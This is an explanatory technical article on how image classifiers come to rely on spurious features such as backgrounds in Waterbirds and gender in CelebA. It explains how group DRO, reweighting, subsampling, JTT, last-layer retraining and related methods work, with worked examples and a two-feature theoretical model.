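# Robust optimisation training and image classifiers' reliance on spurious features

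## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on a spurious feature?

An image classifier, nearly always a neural network these days, takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. It learns from images that people have labelled, and it can use anything in those images that helps to predict the label, including things that have little to do with the task. For example, if most of the training photographs of ducks show water, the classifier may respond to the water as well as to the duck. A classifier that does this will do worse on a duck in a field. The water is a spurious feature, meaning a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird itself, which does determine the label, is the core feature.

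Much of the research uses the same two datasets, one of which is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to test group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other birds are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

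The other dataset, CelebA, consists of ordinary photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, as the dataset's annotators recorded it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the training counts for both datasets. In CelebA, 94% of the blond faces in the training set are labelled female.

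| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 1% |

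Each row is a group, meaning all the images that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. A group is aligned if the usual association between the two holds, as with waterbirds on water, and conflicting if it doesn't, as with waterbirds on land.

The two datasets differ in how well the spurious feature predicts the label. In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background could get 95% of the training images right. In CelebA, only 2% of the male faces are blond, but three-quarters of the female faces aren't blond either, so a classifier that used only gender could do no better than one that always answered "not blond", which is right for 85% of the images. Non-blond women are formally a conflicting group, but they are also the largest of the four groups. Blond men are the only group that is both conflicting and rare.

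Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The survey also distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a model's use of it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) provides some evidence for this distinction from classifiers for facial attributes in CelebA. The labels "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training data, but when the researchers edited faces to change one classifier's score, the other's moved little. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the data, yet their classifiers' scores moved together. Correlations in a training set can therefore suggest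 which features a classifier might rely on, but they don't establish that it does.

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training images,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and the loss ℓ a number that grows as the score for the right label falls. Every image counts the same. A group with 56 of 4,795 images could lose 40% of its right answers and average accuracy would drop by less than half a percentage point. For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On the training images, the same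 networks were at least 99.9% accurate in every group, so nothing in their training accuracy gave the problem away.

### Accuracy, decodability and reliance

A classifier relies on a spurious feature to the extent that its output changes when only that feature of an image changes. Researchers often use worst-group accuracy to measure this reliance. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls it "the standard metric for evaluating whether models use spurious correlations", and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) reasons that it will be high if a model doesn't exploit them. Worst-group accuracy works reasonably well as a warning sign, but it measures how often the classifier is right rather than how much its output changes with the spurious feature.

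Suppose a classifier gives a waterbird on a lake a "waterbird" score of 0.95, but gives the same bird pasted into a forest only 0.60. Any score above 0.5 counts as "waterbird", so accuracy on this pair is 100%, even though the background alone changed the score by 0.35. That difference can cause an error when something else also lowers the score. If a murky photograph took another 0.15 off each score, the classifier would still label the bird on the lake correctly, at 0.80, but would get the bird in the forest wrong, at 0.45.

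A small piece of algebra shows what accuracy misses here. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which isn't about images, splits a predictor's squared error into two parts, on the condition that the spurious feature tells nothing more about the right answer once the core feature is known:

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

Here h is the output, y the right answer, and h̄ the output averaged over the values of the spurious feature. The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes. For the waterbird, with both backgrounds equally common, h̄ is 0.775 and the right answer is 1. The squared error of the averaged output is 0.225² ≈ 0.051, and the background adds 0.175² ≈ 0.031. The background therefore accounts for more than a third of the total squared error, even though the classifier makes no mistakes.

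The link between accuracy and reliance holds in one direction, at least for data like Waterbirds. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define zero reliance as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input as it would have been had the irrelevant factor taken the value z, with all else fixed. They prove that when the label affects the input and not the reverse, such a predictor must have the same distribution of outputs for every value of the irrelevant factor among examples with the same label. So if the waterbirds for each background were chosen at random, a real gap in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land is good evidence of reliance.

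The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no statistical independence of this kind limits how often a yes-or-no prediction flips when the irrelevant factor changes. For example, suppose a classifier recognises 80% of waterbirds on any background, another 10% (gulls, say) only on water, and the last 10% (ducks) only on land. Its accuracy on waterbirds is 90% on either background, but swapping the backgrounds changes its answer for one waterbird in five.

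Low accuracy on a group can also have causes other than the spurious feature. Suppose that the blond men in CelebA tend to have shorter hair than the blond women. A classifier that looked only at hair would have fewer pixels to go on and might miss more of the men, although a change to the face alone wouldn't move its score. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports something similar for weak classifiers of dog breeds, whose mistakes often came from underfitting or from confusion between breeds. The same work found two networks with high accuracy at detecting glasses that relied on different features. (The hair example also shows that "only the spurious feature changes" is an easier idea for pasted birds than for faces. Nobody can swap the gender of a photographed face without deciding what happens to the hair.)

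A feature can be decodable even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. A classifier turns an image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and the last layer weights those numbers to produce the score. A feature is decodable to the extent that a simple second classifier can identify it from the representation. Izmailov and colleagues found that a linear classifier using one ordinary network's representation of Waterbirds images identified the background with 91.4% accuracy even in the worst group. That figure alone doesn't show how much the background affects the bird score. If a representation had just two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and the last layer gave the background a weight of zero, the background would be perfectly decodable but the classifier wouldn't rely on it at all. Raising that weight would increase reliance without changing decodability.

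Real networks also show this difference between what can be decoded and what affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) trained to count objects. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the patches showing the objects, but replacing the network's internal values for those patches no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, replacing these values changed the prediction, even though the count was hard to decode from them.

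### What "black box" can mean

An outsider's access to the model determines which of these quantities they can measure, and "black box", the usual term for limited access, covers quite different situations. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use it narrowly, for a tester who chooses inputs and sees outputs. They define white-box access as access to the weights, activations and gradients, and grey-box access as anything in between. They class access to training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *UNBOX* (2026) stays close to the narrow sense of "black box", using only a classifier's output probabilities. Cohen and colleagues lack the training data and also call their classifiers black boxes, but their method needs the classifier's gradients, which Casper and colleagues would class as white-box access. Even a tester who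 has all the weights may lack the training data, because white-box access typically excludes it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

The test with the waterbird on two backgrounds requires only the system's outputs, provided they include scores. If the system returns only a label, the tester sees "waterbird" twice and can't see the 0.35 change in score. The tester also has to think of swapping the background. Gradients help with this because they show which small changes to an image would lower the score fastest, so the tester can generate edits without naming a feature in advance. Testing whether a feature can be decoded requires access to the internal representation. Without the training data, the tester can't build a table of groups like the one above, even with full access to the weights, and so can't check which features went with the label or which combinations were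 rare.

### Why ordinary training picks up spurious features

A network can minimise the ERM objective without using the bird, because the background predicts the label in 95% of the Waterbirds training images and a large network can memorise the exceptions. This does not explain why training so often favours the spurious feature when the core feature would fit every image.

Classifiers rely on spurious features partly because simple rules take few bits to describe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Under a rule p, the description's length is L(p) + N·D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training images, and D(p) is the number of extra bits needed per image because the rule predicts imperfectly. A background rule has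 a smaller L but a larger D than a rule based on the bird, so the bird rule gives a shorter total only when N is large enough. Based on the group counts for Waterbirds, knowing the background leaves roughly 1,170 bits of uncertainty about the 4,795 labels. On this account, even a perfect bird rule is worth learning only if it takes fewer than about 1,170 more bits to describe than the background rule. In experiments on coloured handwritten digits, networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. More data doesn't always help, however, because with enough of it a complicated spurious feature can also shorten the total description.

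A network's reliance on a feature depends on how available the feature is, meaning how easily the network can pick it up, as well as on how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied the two separately and found that deep networks tend to favour the more available feature, sometimes over a more predictive one. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background fills far more of the picture than the bird does, which may make it more available.

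LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, also prove how this happens during training in a very small, two-layer network. The core feature requires comparing two inputs, while the spurious feature is a single input that usually equals the label. The network's weight on the spurious input grows exponentially, so the network soon classifies the aligned examples with a wide margin. Their loss is then close to zero, which leaves little to drive learning of the core feature. By the time the network would have learned the core feature without the spurious one, its accuracy is near 100% on aligned examples and near zero on conflicting ones. The theorem covers only extreme cases, in which the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. When the share is constant, as in Waterbirds, preliminary evidence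 suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the spurious one.

Standard evaluation often fails to detect reliance on a spurious feature because validation and test images usually come from the same source as the training images and share their correlations. Delzer and Bender (2026) make this point in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They cite a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common the disease was at each hospital. Its accuracy could look fine until someone tested it at a hospital with different markers.

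## How do group-robust training methods work?

A developer who suspects that a feature is spurious can label its value in each training image. Group-robust methods use these labels to raise accuracy on the conflicting groups, which contribute very little to the average loss that ERM minimises. Group DRO is the usual baseline, and most alternatives are simpler or need fewer labels.

### Group DRO

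Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for a range of possible test data, rather than only for data like the training set. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions, the uncertainty set, and looks for parameters that keep the expected loss low even under the worst of them:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

If 𝒬 is very broad, the worst case may be an implausible one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore allow only mixtures of the groups. The shares of the four Waterbirds groups can change in any way, while the images within each group stay typical of that group. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the worst group. On a finite training set, the objective becomes

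min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i ∈ g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest mean loss, that mean is the value of the objective, and the other 4,739 images don't affect it.

An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest average loss at every step, which sometimes made training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group and change the weights gradually. The weights always add up to one. With batches of images, each update has four steps:

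1. Draw a batch of training images, with each group equally likely to appear.
2. Compute the mean loss L_g of each group in the batch.
3. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Change the parameters θ by a small step that lowers the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Here are two updates with invented losses. All four weights start at 0.25, and η is 0.5, large enough to make the changes easy to see.

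| Group | Loss at update 1 | Weight after update 1 | Loss at update 2 | Weight after update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The first update multiplies the weight of the waterbirds on land by exp(0.5 × 2.0) ≈ 2.72, and the weight of the landbirds on land by only exp(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.05. The parameter step then lowers the loss on waterbirds on land from 2.0 to 1.4, while the loss on landbirds on land rises slightly. The second update starts from the new weights, so the changes build up. After this update, the 56 waterbirds on land have 54% of the total weight, compared with about 1% under ERM. If all four losses became equal, step 3 would multiply every weight by the same factor and the weights would stop changing.

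These updates change the running time of ordinary training by less than 5%. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the algorithm's error after T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The method needs a group label for every training image and, as Delzer and Bender note, every validation image, but the finished classifier doesn't need group labels.

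### Why group DRO needs regularisation

The group weights can shift only while the groups' losses differ. A large network that trains for long enough fits every training image, so all the losses approach zero, and the ERM solution is then close to optimal for group DRO as well. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO networks to convergence with standard settings and found that they fitted every training group almost perfectly, as the ERM networks had. On CelebA, the group DRO networks did no better than ERM on the worst group of test images.

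Group DRO did much better when the researchers kept the network from fitting all the training images. One way was to strengthen the ℓ2 penalty, a term λ‖θ‖² in the loss that keeps the parameters small, by raising λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA. The other was to stop training after one epoch, a single pass through the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

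| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Average test accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 97.4% throughout. Regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy and raised group DRO's because a regularised network must misclassify some training images, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for the group DRO network. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's high accuracy on the rare training images carried over to new ones.

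Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement at convergence, which is true on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where it was still 17 points ahead of ERM. The group weights may influence what the network learns early in training, before the losses vanish. Regularisation still added another 8 or 9 points on Waterbirds.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group of Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training has to fit the small group more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%,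 while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. After a search over more settings, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, which later papers often quote.

### Fixed weights and smaller training sets

Group reweighting gives every group the same total weight throughout training. It minimises (1/m) Σ_g L_g, where m is the number of groups, usually by drawing images from each group equally often. In the example above, the waterbirds on land would keep a weight of 0.25 however high their loss was. Group subsampling balances the groups by discarding images until every group is the same size as the smallest. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Both methods need group labels for the training set, and both remove the correlation between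 background and label from the data the network trains on.

Fixed weights can't always replace the changing weights of group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed weighting of the data. If the loss is not convex, there may be no such weighting. Their counterexample has two data points and a compromise solution at which neither point's loss exceeds 0.6. But under any fixed weights, the weighted loss is lowest at a solution that suits one point and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

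In their experiments, reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, somewhat below group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found smaller differences, which are within the variation between repeated runs. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 89.1%, reweighting 87.6% and group DRO 87.1%. On CelebA, subsampling reached 85.6%, reweighting 84.3% and group DRO 86.9%. An epoch of subsampling took about an eighth of the time.

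Idrissi and colleagues' ERM networks also did surprisingly well, at 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for these four methods, averaged over four datasets, two of them text. Part of the improvement that papers attribute to a training objective may therefore come from using group labels to choose the settings.

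Reweighting depends on regularisation more than subsampling does. The reason is clearest for logistic regression, a linear classifier. If a line can separate the two classes, unregularised training converges to the line with the widest margin, and only the data points nearest to the line determine where it lies. Changing the weights of those points doesn't move the line, but removing some of them can. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. When they considered only weakly regularised networks, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling, again averaged over the four datasets.

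Reweighting resembles subsampling if it stops early. In one epoch of 4,795 draws from Waterbirds, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times on average, but about 70% of the landbirds on land don't appear.

### Finding the rare images without group labels

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of a first network as a substitute. Their method, JTT, trains a network with ERM for a limited time and collects the set E of training images that it gets wrong. At this stage a network tends to fit the images for which the spurious feature gives the right answer, so the rare conflicting images should be common in E. A second network then minimises

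λ Σ_{i ∈ E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i ∉ E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

so that each image in E counts λ times.

On Waterbirds, E contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of E. The paper's figures imply that about half of E consisted of waterbirds on water, which are an aligned group. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies many of these because waterbirds are rare in the training set, whatever the background. When the researchers removed these images from E, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each image in E with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work mainly as approximate group reweighting, and which particular images it selects matters little.

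JTT still needs group labels for some validation images, to choose λ and the length of the first training. When these settings were chosen for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to choose the settings. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, however, JTT did about as well as well-tuned ERM on Waterbirds (85.6% against 85.5%) and worse on CelebA (75.6% against 79.7%), which casts doubt on how much the second training adds.

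DRO can also work without groups by minimising the average loss of a fixed fraction of the images, those with the highest losses at the time. Liu and colleagues got only 75.9% on Waterbirds this way. The set of high-loss images kept changing during training and at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves most of the network as ERM trained it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. If z(x) is the network's internal representation of an image and w holds the new layer's weights, the objective is

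min_w (1/N) Σ ℓ(w · z(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖w‖₁,

where N is the number of images in the balanced set. The penalty ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes many of them to exactly zero. This helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of values in the representation.

The balanced set consists of all validation images from the smallest group and equally large random samples from the others. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the sampling ten times and average the resulting weights. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, without group labels for the training set. However, it uses the labelled validation images for training as well as for choosing settings, which gives it an advantage over methods that only tune on them. Reusing the original training images for the last layer worked less well. DFR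 also depends on the ERM network having learned the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it.

### From losses to representations

Group DRO, reweighting, subsampling, JTT and DFR all use losses computed separately for each image. They differ in how much each image counts and in which parameters can change. None of their objectives compares the output for a bird on water with the output for the same bird on land. DFR's extra penalty doesn't either, since it applies equally to weights on the bird and on the background.

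Suppose one classifier gives every waterbird a score of 0.80 on any background. Another gives half of them 0.90 on water and 0.71 on land, and the other half the reverse. With the usual loss, −ln of the score for the right label, both classifiers have a mean loss of 0.22 on waterbirds in either group. If they also give landbirds the same scores, the group DRO objective has the same value for both, even though swapping the background changes the second classifier's score on waterbirds by 0.19. Group-robust methods may well reduce reliance on the background, because that is one way to do better on images where the bird and background conflict, but their objectives don't require it.

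In *FLAC*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) add a penalty on the representation itself. They designed it mainly for attributes such as gender in photographs of faces, but birds make a simpler example. The procedure starts with a second network that captures the spurious feature, here the background. This network can learn to recognise backgrounds from a different dataset, so the bird images need no background labels. If no such dataset exists, an ordinary ERM network that relies on the background can be used instead.

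In each batch, FLAC selects pairs of images with the same label but different backgrounds, and pairs with different labels but the same background. Two backgrounds count as the same if the second network's representations of the two images are similar enough. FLAC measures the similarity of two representations a and b by K(a, b) = 1/(1 + ‖a − b‖), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For each image j, it then computes two sets of shares over the selected partners i:

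p(i|j) = K(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Σₖ K(hₖ, hⱼ),

r(i|j) = (1 − K(bᵢ, bⱼ)) / Σₖ (1 − K(bₖ, bⱼ)).

Here h is the classifier's representation just before its last layer, and b is the second network's representation. The penalty is Σ (r − p)(log r − log p), which is zero if the two sets of shares match. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus α times this penalty.

Suppose a waterbird on land has two partners in the batch, a waterbird on water and a landbird on land. The second network computes their similarities to the first image as 0.2 and 0.8, so the target shares r are 0.8 and 0.2. If the classifier's own similarities are 0.3 and 0.6, its shares p are 0.33 and 0.67, and the penalty is 0.97. Training reduces the penalty by moving the representations of the two waterbirds closer together and those of the two birds on land further apart. The penalty reaches zero when the classifier's similarity for the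 two waterbirds is four times its similarity for the two birds on land.

FLAC thus targets the spurious feature more directly than the other methods. Sarridis and colleagues prove that the representation becomes statistically independent of the spurious feature, but only in an ideal case where the second network separates the feature's values almost perfectly and both parts of the loss reach zero. The penalty compares images of different birds, so it doesn't measure how changing the background affects a single image. Their experiments mainly measured accuracy. In one, each handwritten digit had a coloured background that matched the digit in 99.9% of the training images. On test images without this association, the classifier was 11.8% accurate after ordinary training and 89.3% accurate after FLAC training with the same basic loss. The penalty is numerically tiny, so α has to be set carefully.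 The researchers set it to 30,000 for blond hair in CelebA.

### Shifts within groups and wrong labels

Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but it assumes that the training images in each group are typical of that group. This is risky for waterbirds on land, which have only 56 training images. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes group-conditional DRO, a 2021 variant that adds weights for individual examples within each group, so that training can also emphasise part of a group.

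Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, go further and allow the images themselves to differ from those in the training set. ("Ambiguity set" is another name for the uncertainty set.) Theirs has two levels: the groups' shares can change freely, and the distribution within each group can move a limited distance from the training images. They minimise an upper bound on the worst loss over this set:

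min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g · (1/n_g) Σ_{i ∈ g} max_{‖z′ − z(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ε_g} ℓ(z′, yᵢ).

The inner maximum is the last layer's highest loss on any representation z′ within a distance ε_g of the actual image's representation. This limit equals ε/√n_g, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Each update first moves the representation one step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves it back within the limit if it has gone too far. It then changes the group weights and the parameters as in group DRO. The worst direction may be unrelated to the background, so this objective penalises sensitivity to changes in the representation generally.

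To test the method, the researchers trained on blond men without glasses in CelebA and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. The hierarchical method reached 72.1%, which was 18 points below its result on the usual split. On Waterbirds, the rare group contained only waterfowl in training and only seabirds in testing. The hierarchical method had a smaller lead there, with 93.7% against group DRO's 91.7%.

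Mislabelled images tend to have high losses, so methods that emphasise high losses also emphasise labelling errors. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA. Small groups are particularly vulnerable if the wrong labels also determine the groups. In Waterbirds, flipping 10% of the labels would then put about 350 landbirds in the group of waterbirds on land, alongside only about 50 real waterbirds.

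Their alternative, POTER, bases an image's weight on similarity rather than loss. It compares the training images with a reference set of correctly labelled validation images, drawn mostly or entirely from the conflicting groups. The comparison uses optimal transport, which matches the two sets so that the total dissimilarity between matched images is as small as possible. POTER matches only images with the same label. Each training image gets a number fᵢ, which is higher if giving that image more weight would increase the total dissimilarity. The image's weight in training is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are. POTER then runs one round of ordinary training with these weights.

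POTER gives little weight to a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, because it looks unlike the reference waterbirds. With 30% of the labels flipped, POTER kept a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. It needs group labels only for the validation images, but the class labels of those images have to be reliable.

On the standard datasets, without flipped labels or shifts within groups, neither variant improves much on group DRO. On Waterbirds, the hierarchical method reached 90.8% and POTER 90.9%, compared with 90.6% for group DRO. On CelebA, both reached 90.4%, compared with 89.3%.

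## Does minimising the worst group's loss remove the spurious feature in theory?

In a model with just two numbers per image, the best classifier for the worst group ignores the spurious feature only if the core feature works equally well in aligned and conflicting groups. The usual argument for group DRO, which omits this condition, is that a rule based on the background fails in some group, so a classifier that has to do well in every group must use the bird. Delzer and Bender write that finding a strategy valid for all the distributions "should only be possible by relying on actual causal features".

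### A classifier with two features

Suppose that two numbers describe each picture of a bird, a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature averages 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The spurious feature averages 2 on water and −2 on land. Both have independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1, so the spurious feature is the clearer signal. The classifier adds the core feature to w times the spurious feature and answers "waterbird" if the total is above zero.

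For a waterbird on water, the total has mean 1 + 2w and variance 1 + w². On land, the mean is 1 − 2w. Landbirds are the mirror image, so the accuracy is

Φ((1 + 2w)/√(1 + w²)) in the aligned groups and

Φ((1 − 2w)/√(1 + w²)) in the conflicting groups,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is a special case of a formula that Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use to study small changes to an input that are designed to mislead a classifier. Here w determines reliance directly, because swapping the background changes the total by 4w.

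| Weight w on the spurious feature | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups | Average, if 95% of images are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.89 | 98.1% | 28.0% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 24.0% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% |

Average accuracy peaks at w ≈ 0.89, but the curve is so flat there that w = 1 does almost as well. The best weight for average accuracy depends on how common the aligned images are. It would be about 0.30 if they made up 80% of the data, and zero if they made up half.

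Worst-group accuracy peaks at w = 0. The worst group's accuracy is Φ((1 − 2|w|)/√(1 + w²)), and moving w away from zero in either direction lowers the numerator and raises the denominator. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, prove that the peak is at w = 0 for any strength of the two features. For any convex loss function, the worst group's loss is also lowest at w = 0. Changing w to −w swaps the losses of the aligned and conflicting groups, so their average is lowest at w = 0, where the two losses are equal, and the higher loss can't be below the average.

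The argument for group DRO is right in this example, and the optimal classifier does not rely on the background. Ignoring the background lowers average accuracy by about 10 points on data like the training set, because the core feature is noisy and the background helps with 95% of the images.

Garg and colleagues compare this optimum with two specialised classifiers, one that handles only aligned images, with w = 2, and one that handles only conflicting images, with w = −2. Each would be 98.7% accurate, 14.6 points better than the single classifier, and they take this as a reason to build networks with separate parts for different groups. But the comparison overstates the specialists' advantage, because somebody would first have to sort the images into aligned and conflicting, and anyone who can do that and can see the background already knows the label.

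A network also has to reach the optimum, and Sagawa and colleagues' unregularised networks often didn't, because they could fit every training image. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses a similar model with many more dimensions and predicts that large networks will rely more on the spurious feature when it is more informative relative to the core feature and when the aligned share is higher.

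### When the aligned images are harder

The symmetry in this example is easy to break. Suppose that photographers get close to a bird only when it turns up somewhere unusual. Birds in their usual habitat are then smaller in the picture and harder to recognise. We can model this by changing the core feature's average in the aligned groups from 1 to 0.5 for waterbirds and from −1 to −0.5 for landbirds, leaving everything else unchanged. The accuracy in the aligned groups becomes Φ((0.5 + 2w)/√(1 + w²)).

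At w = 0, the classifier is now 69.1% accurate in the aligned groups and 84.1% in the conflicting ones. Giving the background some weight raises accuracy in the aligned groups, which are the worst groups. Worst-group accuracy rises with w until the two accuracies are equal, where 0.5 + 2w = 1 − 2w. This happens at w = 0.125, with 77.2% accuracy in every group. The classifier with the best worst-group accuracy therefore uses the spurious feature, and it scores 8 points higher on that measure than the one that ignores it. Minimising the worst group's loss also gives a positive w with the usual loss, because at w = 0 the aligned groups have the higher loss and a small positive w lowers it.

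The equal accuracies hide this reliance. Swapping the background of every aligned image, but not the bird, would lower accuracy on those images from 77.2% to 59.8%, so the classifier would change its answer from right to wrong for 17% of them. The same swap would change 12% of the answers on conflicting images from wrong to right.

If the conflicting images were the harder ones, with a core mean of 0.5, the optimum would be w = −0.125, and the classifier would count a water background as evidence for a landbird. In this model, the optimal weight on the spurious feature is zero only if the core feature alone is equally accurate in the aligned and conflicting groups.

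*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that, in practice, the group with the lowest test accuracy is usually but not always a minority group. About half of the images that JTT's first network misclassified were waterbirds on water, an aligned group, though this may be because waterbirds are rare in the training set.

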